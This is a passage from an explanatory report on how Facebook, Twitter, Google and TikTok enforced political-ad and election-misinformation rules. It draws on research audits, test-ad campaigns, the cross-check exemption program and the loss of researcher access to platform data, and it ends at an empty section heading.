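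Le Pochat and colleagues recommended tougher penalties, such as temporarily stopping repeat violators from advertising. But only 45% of the ads detected as political were political, so automatic penalties would also have hit many car dealers and health services that had broken no rule. More than half of the 13,900 pages with a detected ad had never declared a political ad, and many of the people running them may not have known that Facebook considered their ads political. Facebook could more safely have started with penalties for candidates and parties, whose obligation to declare was clear.

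Facebook's temporary ban on political ads around the 2020 US election gave advertisers a new reason not to declare their ads as political. Declaring an ad had previously meant completing some paperwork, but during the ban it meant the ad could not run. The full ban lasted from November 4, 2020, until March 4, 2021, apart from a short exception for Georgia.

After the election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. The audit calls these ads "very likely political" because the researchers inferred this from the pages' earlier behavior and did not read every ad, though Cybersecurity for Democracy describes them all as political. Some of the most frequent violators sold T-shirts with political messages, while others campaigned on civil rights or the environment. Facebook caught only 3% of the ads that the five pages in the top 75 ran after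 they stopped declaring them. It also failed to notice undeclared ads run after the election by a US senator who had spent almost $10 million on ads.

The count stops on February 9, when data collection ended, so it omits the last few weeks of the ban. Some campaigns ignored the ban and kept running paid ads on Facebook after those that obeyed it had stopped.

### Smaller audits of Facebook and Google

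Edelson and colleagues found that in the archive's first year, advertisers spent at least $37 million on 357,099 ads that ran without a disclosure until Facebook caught them. These made up 9.7% of the ads in the archive, compared with 1.7% in the later audit. The rate may have fallen because advertisers got better at following the rule, or because Facebook caught fewer violations, since the percentages count only those it caught. The later study also allowed less time for detection.

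Le Pochat and colleagues also cite the earlier study to support their high false positive estimate, because Edelson and colleagues found that 79% of a sample of 300 ads did not belong in the archive. This is weak support because the sample came from ads that Facebook had already withdrawn from the archive, some apparently after advertisers had disputed its decisions, so it was likely to contain an unusual number of mistakes.

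In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) tested for false positives more directly by buying ads. In September and October 2018, seven volunteers submitted 477 non-political ads that Facebook or Google might mistake for political ones. Some were for albums by artists who shared a surname with a candidate. Others promoted Veterans Day parades or invited people to visit a national park "before it's destroyed by climate change".

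Facebook blocked 10 of the 238 ads submitted to it, or 4.2%, and nine of the 10 were for parks or parades. Matias and colleagues appealed two of these decisions, and Facebook reversed both, although one could argue that the line about climate change made the park ads political. Google blocked none of the 239 it received, perhaps because it judged them accurately, because its narrower rules did not cover them, or because it was hardly enforcing its rules. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not submit any real campaign ads. They worried about influencing voters, and their university's nonprofit status barred it from electioneering.

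The 4.2% from Matias and colleagues is the share of harmless ads that Facebook blocked, while the 55% from Le Pochat and colleagues' later audit is the share of flagged ads that were harmless, so the two figures do not conflict. The later audit's figure comparable to the 4.2% is 0.14%. It is lower partly because the audit covers ordinary ads that had already passed the first review, whereas Matias and colleagues submitted ads designed to be confusing.

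*Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020) looked for political ads that ran without Facebook's official election label during Brazil's 2018 elections. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook. The extension could not record labeled ads, so all the political ads it collected were undeclared. The researchers' classifier flagged 835 of 38,110 ads as political. They checked 300 of these by hand and found 19 errors and two unclear cases, a precision of about 93%.

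About 2% of the unlabeled ads that these volunteers saw were therefore political. The total contains no declared ads, so this is not a miss rate, although Le Pochat and colleagues compare it with their own figure of 1.57% for Brazil. The wording of some ads is better evidence of Facebook's performance. In 90 of them, the advertiser had written "electoral advertising" or a similar phrase, along with the tax number that Brazilian law required. A search for those words would have found ads that Facebook's system had let through.

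### Test ads with false election claims

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested the platforms with ads that broke their rules on both false claims and political advertising. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, it worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy to submit 20 ads to each of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, half in English and half in Spanish. Some gave the wrong election date or told people to vote twice, and others were meant to discredit the voting process. The researchers did not declare the ads as political, and deleted them before the public could see them.

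Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* on the test reports how many ads each platform approved. The researchers tested Facebook twice, first from an account in the United Kingdom and two days later from one in the United States.

| Platform | English ads approved (of 10) | Spanish ads approved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 9 | 9 |
| Facebook, first test | 3 | 2 |
| Facebook, second test | 2 | 5 |
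| YouTube | 0 | 0 |

TikTok had banned political ads three years earlier, yet it rejected only two of the test ads, both of which claimed that voters needed a COVID-19 vaccination. YouTube rejected all of the ads and banned the researchers' channel, but left their advertising account open. Facebook's decisions were inconsistent. It approved English ads with a changed election date and rejected the Spanish versions, but it twice approved a Spanish ad telling people to vote two times.

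Meta replied that the sample was very small and did not represent the number of political ads it reviewed every day, and that it checks ads both before and after they go live. Twenty ads are too few for a reliable error rate, and the difference between Facebook's two results could be chance. The researchers also could not observe any later checks, because they deleted the ads first. But the ads contained blatant falsehoods, and a platform that approves 18 out of 20 has a serious problem with its first review. TikTok repeated that it prohibits election misinformation and paid political ads, and said it valued outside feedback. Google did not comment.

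YouTube did much worse in Brazil, where it approved every false election ad that Global Witness submitted in a test at about the same time. Facebook had also approved all the ads in a first Brazilian test that August. After Global Witness told the company and tried again, Facebook still approved between 20% and 50%. YouTube had rejected false ads in both Spanish and English in the United States, so weaker performance outside English cannot alone explain its failure in Brazil.

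The platforms' ranking also changed with the kind of ad. In December 2022 the two groups published a test using ads that contained death threats against election workers. According to NYU's *CfD/Global Witness Study Finds Facebook Accepted Threatening Ads*, Facebook did much worse than YouTube and TikTok, even though TikTok had come last in the earlier test.

Global Witness ran another US test shortly before the 2024 election, submitting eight ads to each of the same three platforms. Some ads claimed people could vote online, and others encouraged violence against a candidate or threatened election workers. Inquirer's *TikTok, FB approve ads with US elections disinfo, study says* reports that TikTok and Facebook again approved ads containing obvious falsehoods.

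## Were rules on false election claims applied to everyone alike?

The advertising audits mostly measured how well platforms found ads that broke a rule. False election claims by famous people were much easier to find, since millions of users followed their accounts. Platforms had more difficulty deciding whether to apply the rules to a president in the same way as to anyone else.

In 2020 the platforms often did not apply their rules to everyone alike. Twitter put warnings on hundreds of Donald Trump's posts but did not suspend his account until two days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook left up posts by Trump that its own auditors considered clear violations. It also gave extra protection to millions of prominent users through a system it had barely described in public.

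### What happened to the posts that researchers reported

The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) reports how platforms handled thousands of posts that researchers collected during the 2020 US election. The partnership, a coalition of four research groups, tracked misleading claims about voting. Its analysts opened 79% of the cases. Outside organizations supplied the rest, mostly by passing on reports from election officials. The partnership could alert a company when a post seemed to break its platform's rules. Response rates ranged from 76% of cases at Facebook to 90% at TikTok.

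On December 7, 2020, the partnership's software visited 4,832 links from these cases and recorded what a visitor in the United States would see. The links led to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube.

| What the software found | Share of links |
|---|---|
| No visible action | 65% |
| Label | 21% |
| Post gone | 13% |
| Post hidden behind a warning | 1% |

The partnership chose posts that might break a rule, and a company could reasonably disagree. The software also couldn't detect whether a platform was showing a post to fewer people. For both reasons, the 65% doesn't measure how often the platforms failed to enforce their rules. But some of the missing posts had probably been deleted by the people who wrote them, so the platforms may have removed fewer than 13%.

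The platforms' choices roughly matched their written rules. They were most likely to remove false information about voting procedures, and they acted on more than half of the links to premature claims of victory or claims that the election had been stolen. But the partnership found that some platforms labeled one post and ignored another with the same claim. This can mislead readers, who may assume that a post without a label is true.

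Platforms were also lenient toward accounts that repeatedly spread false claims. The main repeat spreaders included partisan media outlets, influencers and politicians, and most had verified accounts. By February 2021 Twitter had removed only four of the repeat spreaders that the partnership studied, including Trump. It had labeled half of the tweets that Marjorie Taylor Greene, newly elected to Congress, posted after the polls closed on Election Day, but had not suspended her.

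Exceptions for politicians explain only part of this leniency, because many of the repeat spreaders were not politicians. Most platforms also hadn't said how many violations would lead them to ban an account. At the time of the election, only YouTube had a clear public limit, which was three strikes.

### Twitter's labels on Trump's posts

Twitter responded to misleading election tweets in two main ways. On November 12, 2020, it announced that it had labeled about 300,000 of them. People could still read and share most of these, but Twitter had hidden 456 behind warnings and stopped users from liking them, replying to them or retweeting them without adding a comment.

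In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) compared how far Trump's tweets spread after each response. They collected 1,149 of his political tweets from November 1, 2020, to January 8, 2021, when Twitter suspended him. Because they compared Trump's tweets only with one another, his unusual popularity could not explain the differences. They then searched for the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit.

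| Twitter's response | Tweets | Spread on Twitter | Posts on Facebook and Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 830 | Less than labeled tweets | About as many as for labeled tweets |
| Label | 303 | Furthest | About as many as for untouched tweets |
| Block | 16 | Stopped within about an hour | Most |

Blocking clearly worked on Twitter itself. The company usually acted within an hour, and retweets then leveled off almost immediately. The result for labels is harder to interpret, because labeled tweets spread further and for longer than the ones Twitter left alone.

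Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, found the same pattern across many more accounts. The 2,244 labeled tweets he collected from 853 users, most of them posted in November and December 2020, received more engagement than unlabeled ones. But he did not know when Twitter had added each label, and Twitter prioritized popular tweets for labeling, so a tweet's popularity may have led to its label instead of the other way around.

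In *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, Papakyriakopoulos and Goodmann (2022) studied more than 1,200 of Trump's tweets to try to separate the effect of a label from that of the tweet itself. According to Nieman Lab's *Perfect moderation does not exist* (2022), users liked the labeled tweets about 36% more than the others and retweeted them 70% more. Their statistical analysis found that labels overall did not change how readily people shared or engaged with the tweets, but that the falsity of the content did.

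Tweets got less engagement when their labels used the same words or addressed the same topic, and replies were less toxic when the label rebutted the tweet more strongly. The most common label in Zannettou's collection, "This claim about election fraud is disputed," was a weak rebuttal by the researchers' standard because it did not give readers the correct information.

Twitter gave a more favorable estimate, that people had shared labeled tweets with a comment of their own 29% less often, perhaps partly because a prompt warned them before they shared. The partnership had no way to check how well such measures worked.

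Engagement is also an imperfect measure of harm. Zannettou found that many people responded to labeled tweets by debunking or mocking them, though others repeated the false claims. A label might make readers less likely to believe a tweet without making them less likely to share it.

Zannettou's data also bear on the complaint that Twitter enforced its rules against one party. Republicans posted 72.8% of the labeled tweets and Democrats 11.6%. He thought this was probably because Republicans had shared more questionable claims during this period. The percentages alone can't show whether Twitter was biased. A test for bias would have to start with tweets that broke the rules, labeled or not, and compare how often Twitter acted on those from each party.

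### Why blocked posts spread further elsewhere

The messages that Twitter blocked appeared more often on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than Trump's other messages did. On Reddit, they also appeared in communities with more than five times as many subscribers. Twitter's action may have drawn attention to these messages, but the same pattern could appear if the action had no effect.

Suppose Trump writes two tweets, and people on Facebook would repost the first 1,000 times and the second 100 times, whatever Twitter did. If Twitter blocks only the first because it contains a more serious falsehood, the blocked tweet will have ten times as many Facebook posts as the other, even though the block caused none of them. The first tweet was more dramatic, which made people more likely to share it and Twitter more likely to block it.

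Sanderson and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. In the first hour, before most of the blocks had taken effect, people were already retweeting these messages faster than the others. But the blocks may also have increased their spread elsewhere. Some users may have posted a message on Facebook because they could no longer retweet it, or in protest. The researchers could not tell how much each explanation contributed, and with only 16 blocked tweets, a few very popular ones could have greatly affected the averages.

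The results also varied by platform. On Instagram, blocked messages appeared in more posts but received the least engagement per post. The searches on Facebook and Instagram mostly covered large public pages and groups, so they captured little of the sharing among friends.

The study shows that blocking a message on Twitter did not stop it from circulating elsewhere. Someone who never opened Twitter could still see it on Facebook, where a different company decided how to handle it.

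### Facebook's decisions on mail ballots

In May 2020 Trump posted several attacks on voting by mail. According to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Watchdog Rips Inaction Over Misleading Trump 2020 Posts*, he wrote that Michigan had illegally sent absentee ballots to 7.7 million people, and threatened to withhold money from Nevada over "illegal" mail ballots. Facebook had rules against voter suppression, but it left the posts up without a warning.

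Two months later, Facebook published a civil rights audit that criticized this decision. Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, had led the two-year investigation with the law firm Relman Colfax. Michigan Public (2020) reports that the auditors thought Facebook had left up posts by Trump that "clearly violated" its policies, including those on voter suppression. They warned that leaving up the posts on voting set "a terrible precedent" for other politicians and ordinary users, as quoted in The Washington Times (2020).

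The auditors agreed that the written rules had improved. According to a Facebook statement quoted in Android Central's *Facebook auditor issues damning report on response to Trump posts and fact-checking*, they objected to "a reading of our policies that is too narrow." A narrow reading might treat Trump's posts as criticism of state officials, which people may express even when they have the facts wrong. A broader reading would treat the posts as false information about how to vote, because voters who hear from the president that the ballots in their mailboxes are illegal may decide not to use them.

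The audit can't show how often Facebook made such exceptions, because the auditors judged particular decisions and not a random sample of posts. Civil rights groups had also pressed for the investigation, and the auditors wanted stricter rules than Facebook had. Still, Facebook had let the auditors examine its policies for two years, and they concluded that the company had failed to apply a rule it already had.

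Facebook had begun to change its approach before the audit came out. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reports that Facebook promised in June to label posts that broke its rules, even those by politicians.

### Exemptions for politicians and other prominent users

Facebook used outside fact-checkers' ratings to label posts and reduce their distribution, but it excluded politicians' posts from this program. It could still enforce its own rules on voter suppression against politicians, so it could have removed or labeled Trump's posts about mail ballots.

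The newsworthiness allowance let Facebook leave up a post that broke a rule if it decided people had a strong enough interest in seeing the post. Twitter had a similar exception for elected and government officials. Its blocks on Trump's tweets were a compromise under that policy, since people could still click through a warning to read them. The Election Integrity Partnership noted that neither company had made clear whether an official who kept breaking the rules would eventually lose their account.

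Facebook's cross-check program protected a much larger group. The Wall Street Journal revealed its scale in September 2021, using internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to Fortune (2021), it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users* reports, citing the Journal, that Facebook did not later review most of the content flagged under the program.

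Facebook then asked its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals, for advice on the program. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* explains how the program worked by 2022. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post or added a warning once software or a reviewer decided that it broke a rule. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed fully visible while a regional team reviewed it. If that team agreed with the decision, the post went to a more specialized team, which could apply the newsworthiness allowance. Difficult cases could go up to senior executives. A post could go through five reviews before Meta acted, but a single reviewer could end the process by deciding that the post was acceptable.

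These reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. The averages cover all kinds of posts, and Meta tried to review the most harmful ones first. Even so, if a listed candidate posted the wrong voting date on the Sunday before an election, a delay of a few days could leave the post up until polls closed.

Meta had a reasonable argument for checking some decisions again. It tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. It measured the program's success by the share of initial decisions that the extra reviews reversed. That share ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. If Meta flagged 100 posts by listed users, a 90% reversal rate meant that cross-check protected 90 acceptable posts and left 10 violations up during the review. At 30%, it protected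 30 acceptable posts and left 70 violations up.

This calculation assumes that the final decisions were correct. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. Senior reviewers had more time and context, but the company could also consult its public policy and communications staff, who had reasons to avoid offending powerful people. Without accuracy figures, nobody could tell whether a high reversal rate meant Meta was correcting mistakes or excusing violations.

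Meta said the program protected people such as journalists in conflict zones, but the Board concluded that it was built more around business interests. A dedicated team made sure eligible government officials were on the lists, and businesses could qualify through their spending or the revenue they generated. Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

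Meta acknowledged that some accounts had once faced few enforcement actions of any kind because different teams had added overlapping exemptions. Meta said that by the time of the Board's review, the remaining automatic exemptions mostly concerned spam and impersonation. These would have done little to protect a politician who posted false claims about voting.

### Temporary measures before January 6

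Platforms also introduced temporary measures for the election period. In October 2020 Twitter encouraged users to add a comment before sharing a tweet, and stopped showing some recommendations based on what others had liked or followed. These measures applied to everyone, so Twitter didn't have to judge each speaker or claim.

One of Twitter's labels was a notice that official sources might not have called a race. Zannettou found that Twitter used it only in the first week of November. That made sense, because the notice was no longer useful once news organizations had declared a winner. Twitter kept using its label on disputed fraud claims throughout November and December.

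Facebook and Google both relaxed their post-election pauses on political ads for Georgia's January 5 Senate runoffs. *A Guide to Social Media Moderation Policies for the Post-Election Period* (Kraemer, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook restored its full pause on January 6. Google restored its own only after the attack on the Capitol.

The companies had a good reason to make an exception, since Georgia's candidates needed to reach voters, but the presidential result was still in dispute. Facebook timed its renewed ad pause to the voting calendar, while Google acted only after the unrest turned violent. An earlier pause would probably have made little difference on January 6, because so many of the false claims spread through unpaid posts.

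Penalties for repeat violations might have mattered more, but they came late. Twitter published a detailed strike system for its election rules on January 12, four days after permanently suspending Trump. Facebook also suspended him. The Oversight Board later concluded that Meta should have acted sooner against encouragement of violence, and urged it to study how its design choices had helped the fraud claims spread.

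### Whether voters should see what candidates say

Mark Zuckerberg defended Facebook's decisions on Trump's posts by appealing to free speech. There is a strong argument for this defense, because voters have good reason to want to know what candidates say, including when they lie. If a company removes a candidate's false statement, it may also remove evidence that voters could use against that candidate.

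In *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* (2024), the Oversight Board calls voters' right to hear politicians' views "essential" and says that falsehood alone can't justify restricting speech. It wants Meta to remove political posts only when necessary to prevent real harm, and recommends labeling many AI-generated fakes instead of removing them.

The Oversight Board does not allow threats of violence. When Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence months before an election, the Board rejected the claim that his post was newsworthy. Cambodians could hardly benefit from an open debate if one side was threatening the other. The Board ordered Meta to remove the post and recommended suspending him for six months. Meta refused to suspend him, and the Board warned that this set a dangerous precedent for other rulers who use the company's platforms to intimidate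 critics.

The argument about voters also supports some exemptions better than others. With a notice like the one Twitter put on Trump's blocked tweets, voters can read a statement and learn that it broke a rule, and both are useful to them. Under cross-check, they saw only the post. Meta did not tell the public who was on the lists, and people who reported a listed user's post did not learn that it would receive special treatment. The argument also does not justify protecting a business because of how much it spends on ads.

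Facebook had disclosed cross-check in a July 2018 blog post, which described a second layer of review for certain pages and profiles (The Desk, 2021). But an internal review the following year, quoted by The Independent, found that "we are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." When the Board considered Trump's suspension in 2021, Facebook mentioned the program only in answer to a question, and said that it applied to a "small number of decisions." That may have been true relative to the billions of posts on Facebook, but the description omitted that millions of users were on the lists.

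After asking for the Board's advice, Meta fully answered only 58 of the Board's 74 questions and refused to reveal who was on the lists, citing privacy law. The Board believed Meta could have disclosed more without breaking the law. Meta had also repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading, because few ordinary users' posts ever reached a reviewer who could apply all the exceptions.

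The Board recommended that Meta publish its criteria for the lists and publicly mark the accounts of listed officials, candidates and business partners. It also recommended hiding the most harmful posts during review. In later election lessons for the whole industry, the Board called for adequate enforcement in every country, including unprofitable markets, and for tough penalties for leaders who repeatedly incite violence. It also warned companies against letting governments use claims of disinformation to silence critics, which can happen in the same election where a platform is too lenient with officials.

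Special treatment for prominent users has continued. Meta still had a list-based review in April 2024, when it renamed the program Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. X, formerly Twitter, went further in 2023 by lowering its newsworthiness threshold, which allowed more accounts to qualify for an exemption.

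## Who could check the platforms' enforcement?

Without documents leaked by an employee, the public would not have learned how many users Facebook's cross-check program protected. Outsiders normally had to rely on four kinds of evidence.

| Source | What outsiders could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Ad library | Ads that the advertiser or platform had identified as political | Political ads that the platform had missed, once they stopped running |
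| Transparency report | How often the company took action | How many violations it missed |
| Data donated by users | What volunteers saw on their own screens | What everyone else saw |
| Data interface | Public posts and people's reactions to them, in bulk | Private posts, and the reasons for a company's decisions |

The companies ran the ad libraries and data interfaces and wrote the transparency reports. They could also block the software that volunteers used to record what the platforms showed them.

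### Faults in the ad libraries

Facebook's Ad Library was the most useful of the early archives. The company told The Independent that it offered more transparency about political ads than television, radio or any other digital platform. But the library's records had gaps, even for ads that Facebook had correctly identified as political.

Researchers could request these records through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software collect data automatically. The API gave the spending on each ad only as a range, such as $0 to $100, so a thousand ads in that range could have cost anything up to $100,000. Facebook also published exact totals for each combination of page and "Paid for by" line, but only when the total was above $100. Edelson and colleagues found that 57% of the combinations fell below that threshold. The missing amounts came to at most $7.1 million,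 about 1% of all spending in the library. But an advertiser could keep a campaign out of the exact totals by dividing it among many small pages.

Ads also disappeared from Facebook's library. Edelson and colleagues could not retrieve 16,160 ads that Facebook's own summary report included. They had also saved copies of 7,817 ads that the API no longer returned. Some ads were missing because of software faults. Facebook had withdrawn others after changing its rules, for example when it exempted news publishers and applied the exemption to old ads. It had apparently removed others, including ads from candidates, which clearly belonged in the library, because advertisers disputed its decisions. After the researchers contacted Facebook, it restored 46,210 ads that it had left out by mistake.

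On December 10, 2019, two days before the British general election, about 74,000 ads disappeared from Facebook's ad library, 40% of the political ads it held for the United Kingdom. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that its staff had worked around the clock to fix the bug and had kept the public informed. Laura Edelson, who led the NYU research, thought the company had said far too little about the failure of what she called "a security system for elections."

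That May, the API had also malfunctioned during the European Parliament elections. Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser, counted 12 major bugs, according to Verdict. One made the API return the same results endlessly. Researchers reported the problems repeatedly, but Edelson said Facebook fixed the endless loop only after The New York Times wrote about the API.

Even when the API worked, researchers could not easily tell whether they had found all the ads. Mozilla's *Facebook’s Ad Archive API is Inadequate* criticized Facebook for requiring keyword searches and not letting people download the whole archive. A search for "immigration" would miss an ad that said only "close the border." Edelson and colleagues avoided keyword searches by taking a list of pages from Facebook's summary report and requesting each page's ads, and discovered that some were missing.

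Similar problems remained years later. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes an attempt to collect examples of political uses of AI in the 2024 US election. Meta and Google required some political advertisers to disclose digitally created content, and labeled those ads. But the data researchers could download did not include the label, so research assistants had to look through the ads one by one for a small gray line of text. The team found only 71 examples across all its sources. With such poor data, it could not tell whether campaigns had rarely used AI or the team had missed most cases.

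European law now requires large platforms to keep ad libraries, but when Mozilla and the research firm CheckFirst tested the libraries of a dozen services, including Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, they found missing data and bugs. Mozilla's *X’s transparency tools ‘an utter disappointment’* was most critical of X, formerly Twitter.

Companies can also make old records harder to find. Google stopped carrying political ads in the European Union in 2025. In its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025), Google announced the end of its EU political ads report but promised that past election ads would remain public in its general ad archive, subject to its retention policies. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* reports that visitors could then no longer select political ads from any EU country. Even if the ads are still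 in the archive, someone studying an Irish election has to know which advertisers to look for.

Meta is deleting the oldest ads in its library because it keeps them for only seven years. In *The disappearing ad library*, Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for transparency in political advertising, expected the deletions to reach British ads in late 2025 and EU ads in April 2026. It argued that Meta could keep the ads at almost no cost.

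### What a count of removals leaves out

Transparency reports covered unpaid posts as well as ads, but the companies chose which figures to publish. Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) gives one of the best-known of these figures. From March 2020 to Election Day, Facebook removed more than 265,000 pieces of content in the United States for breaking its rules on voter interference. To judge that enforcement, readers also need to know how much violating content the company missed.

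Suppose users publish 10,000 false posts about how to vote. The company removes 400, and its software finds 380 of those before any user reports them. The company can truthfully announce that it removed 400 posts and found 95% of them itself, although it left 9,600 up. If it removes 800 the next year, it may have become better at finding false posts, or people may have published twice as many.

Something similar happened with Facebook's figures on hate speech. In 2020 the company said that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 95% before users reported it. Internal documents that came out later included an estimate that Facebook took action on as little as 3% to 5% of all hate speech. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies, noted that the two statements did not technically contradict each other. Frances Haugen, who leaked the documents, told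 the UK Parliament that people might mistake a later figure of 97% for the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught.

Facebook replied that people should judge it by prevalence, the share of all content views that involve hate speech. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) put this at about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. Prevalence is a better measure than a count of removals because it includes posts the company missed. It also falls when the company shows a hateful post to fewer people without removing it. Prevalence could therefore be low even if Facebook removed only a small share of hate speech.

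Outsiders can't check Facebook's estimate of hate speech prevalence without a sample of what users saw, and they may define hate speech differently. An average for the whole service is also little help in judging how it handled a local election. A false polling date could reach every voter in a small county without noticeably changing the average. For voter interference, Facebook announced the number of removals without estimating how many violations remained.

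### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Volunteers can help researchers find ads that a platform has missed. Before Facebook had an ad library, a team led by Young Mie Kim at the University of Wisconsin gave people a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. Splinter's *New Study Shows Facebook Was Overrun With 'Suspicious' Ads* reports that 9,519 participants collected 5 million ads in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign. The team identified 228 groups that had bought political ads and classified 122 as suspicious because it could find no public information about them.

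Those volunteers were not a random sample of Facebook users, so the researchers could not simply extrapolate their results to the whole country. An ad aimed at a few hundred people in one town might have reached none of them. But the extension recorded ads whether or not Facebook considered them political, as did the one used in the Brazilian study of unlabeled election ads.

NYU's Ad Observatory project used the same method. Its extension, Ad Observer, also collected Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations, which included targeting information missing from the Ad Library. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers who ran the project, including Edelson, and cut off their access to the platform.

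Clark (2021) gave Facebook's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the extension broke the company's rules against scraping, the automated copying of data from its site, and that it gathered the usernames and profile links of people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, and that October it gave them 45 days to stop. It later offered them its own data on the targeting of 2020 election ads, but they declined.

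Facebook had reason to be cautious, because it had recently settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for $5 billion over the misuse of users' personal data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But the researchers said the Ad Observer extension collected information only about advertisers, not about the volunteers or their friends. The two sides may partly have been describing the same data, since advertisers have profiles too. Facebook's offer of data could not resolve the dispute either, because the company would have chosen what to include, while Ad Observer recorded what people actually saw.

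Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order." According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the company soon clarified that the extension had violated privacy terms Facebook wrote in response to the order, not the order itself. Samuel Levine, the acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, still objected to the original statement in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days after the ban. He wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

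Levine's letter did not require Facebook to restore the researchers' access. He said it was not the FTC's role to resolve such individual disputes. The Knight Institute, which represented Edelson and her colleague Damon McCoy, called on Facebook to restore the accounts. A Mozilla researcher told BuzzFeed News that Facebook had earlier deployed software to disable the foundation's own browser extension.

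### The end of free access to Twitter and CrowdTangle

Twitter was much easier to study. From 2006 anyone could use its API for free to collect public tweets, and researchers used them to trace false claims and find automated accounts. Researchers could not learn from the API why Twitter had labeled one tweet and not another, but they could collect enough tweets to look for patterns.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access to its API. Musk said that charging $100 a month would "clean things up greatly" by deterring bots (Stokel-Walker, 2023, *Twitter’s API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots*). According to the Knight Institute, more than 83 organizations and 450 individuals asked Twitter to reconsider.

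Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk* (2023) lists the prices Twitter settled on in March for access to tweets. Academics could previously collect 100 million tweets a month for free. The $100 plan allowed 10,000, and plans for larger users cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research protested that researchers could no longer afford to follow even the 535 members of Congress. Researchers had told the coalition about more than 250 projects that the change would put at risk.

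Twitter kept a free plan for posting tweets but not for reading them, which is what researchers need to do. This makes the explanation about bots hard to accept, because spam bots need to post. Nieman Lab thought Twitter was desperate for revenue. Twitter said it was looking for new ways to serve academics and that they could use the paid plans in the meantime.

A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, its own most useful monitoring tool. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) describes how widely researchers, watchdog groups and journalists had used it to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram. It updated in real time, so they could notice a false claim while it was still spreading. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2024), civil society groups and researchers asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until at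 least the end of January 2025, after the US election and inauguration, but Meta shut it down on August 14, 2024.

According to CrowdTangle's help page, the closure would let Meta concentrate on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, designed to meet new legal requirements and Meta's own privacy and security standards. Meta had also long argued that CrowdTangle gave a misleading picture, according to Nieman Lab. That argument had some merit, because CrowdTangle counted likes, comments and shares, and a post that provoked many angry comments may have reached fewer people than one that most readers scrolled past without reacting.

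The Washington Times (2024) reports that the Content Library covers Facebook pages, groups and events, and public profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. An independent data archive at the University of Michigan decides who gets access, so Meta can't simply turn away its critics. But applicants must belong to an academic or nonprofit organization. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* notes that this excludes most journalists. It also quotes Brandi Geurkink of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, who had heard from researchers that searches with hundreds of results on CrowdTangle produced fewer than 50 in the new library. These reports were anecdotal, but the researchers could no longer check them by running the same searches on both tools.

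### The cuts at Stanford

Researchers also need an institution that will support their work. The Stanford Internet Observatory helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which recorded what platforms did with thousands of misleading posts in 2020. The Observatory's founding director was Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who had disclosed the Russian ads. He left in November 2023, and Michigan Public (2024) reports that Stanford did not renew research manager Renée DiResta's contract in 2024.

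Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that the observatory would stop researching elections but continue its work on child safety. Conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, accusing them of colluding with the government to censor speech, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending them. A Republican-led House committee had also subpoenaed documents, including some from students. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said that lawsuits and congressional investigations were discouraging legitimate research.

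The committee was investigating whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with companies" to censor lawful speech, according to The Washington Times. That was a reasonable question to ask about a project that passed on reports from election officials to platforms. But the project also measured how the platforms responded, which can be done without asking them to remove posts. Stanford stopped both the reporting and the measurement when it gave up election research.

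### Meta's work with academics on the 2020 election

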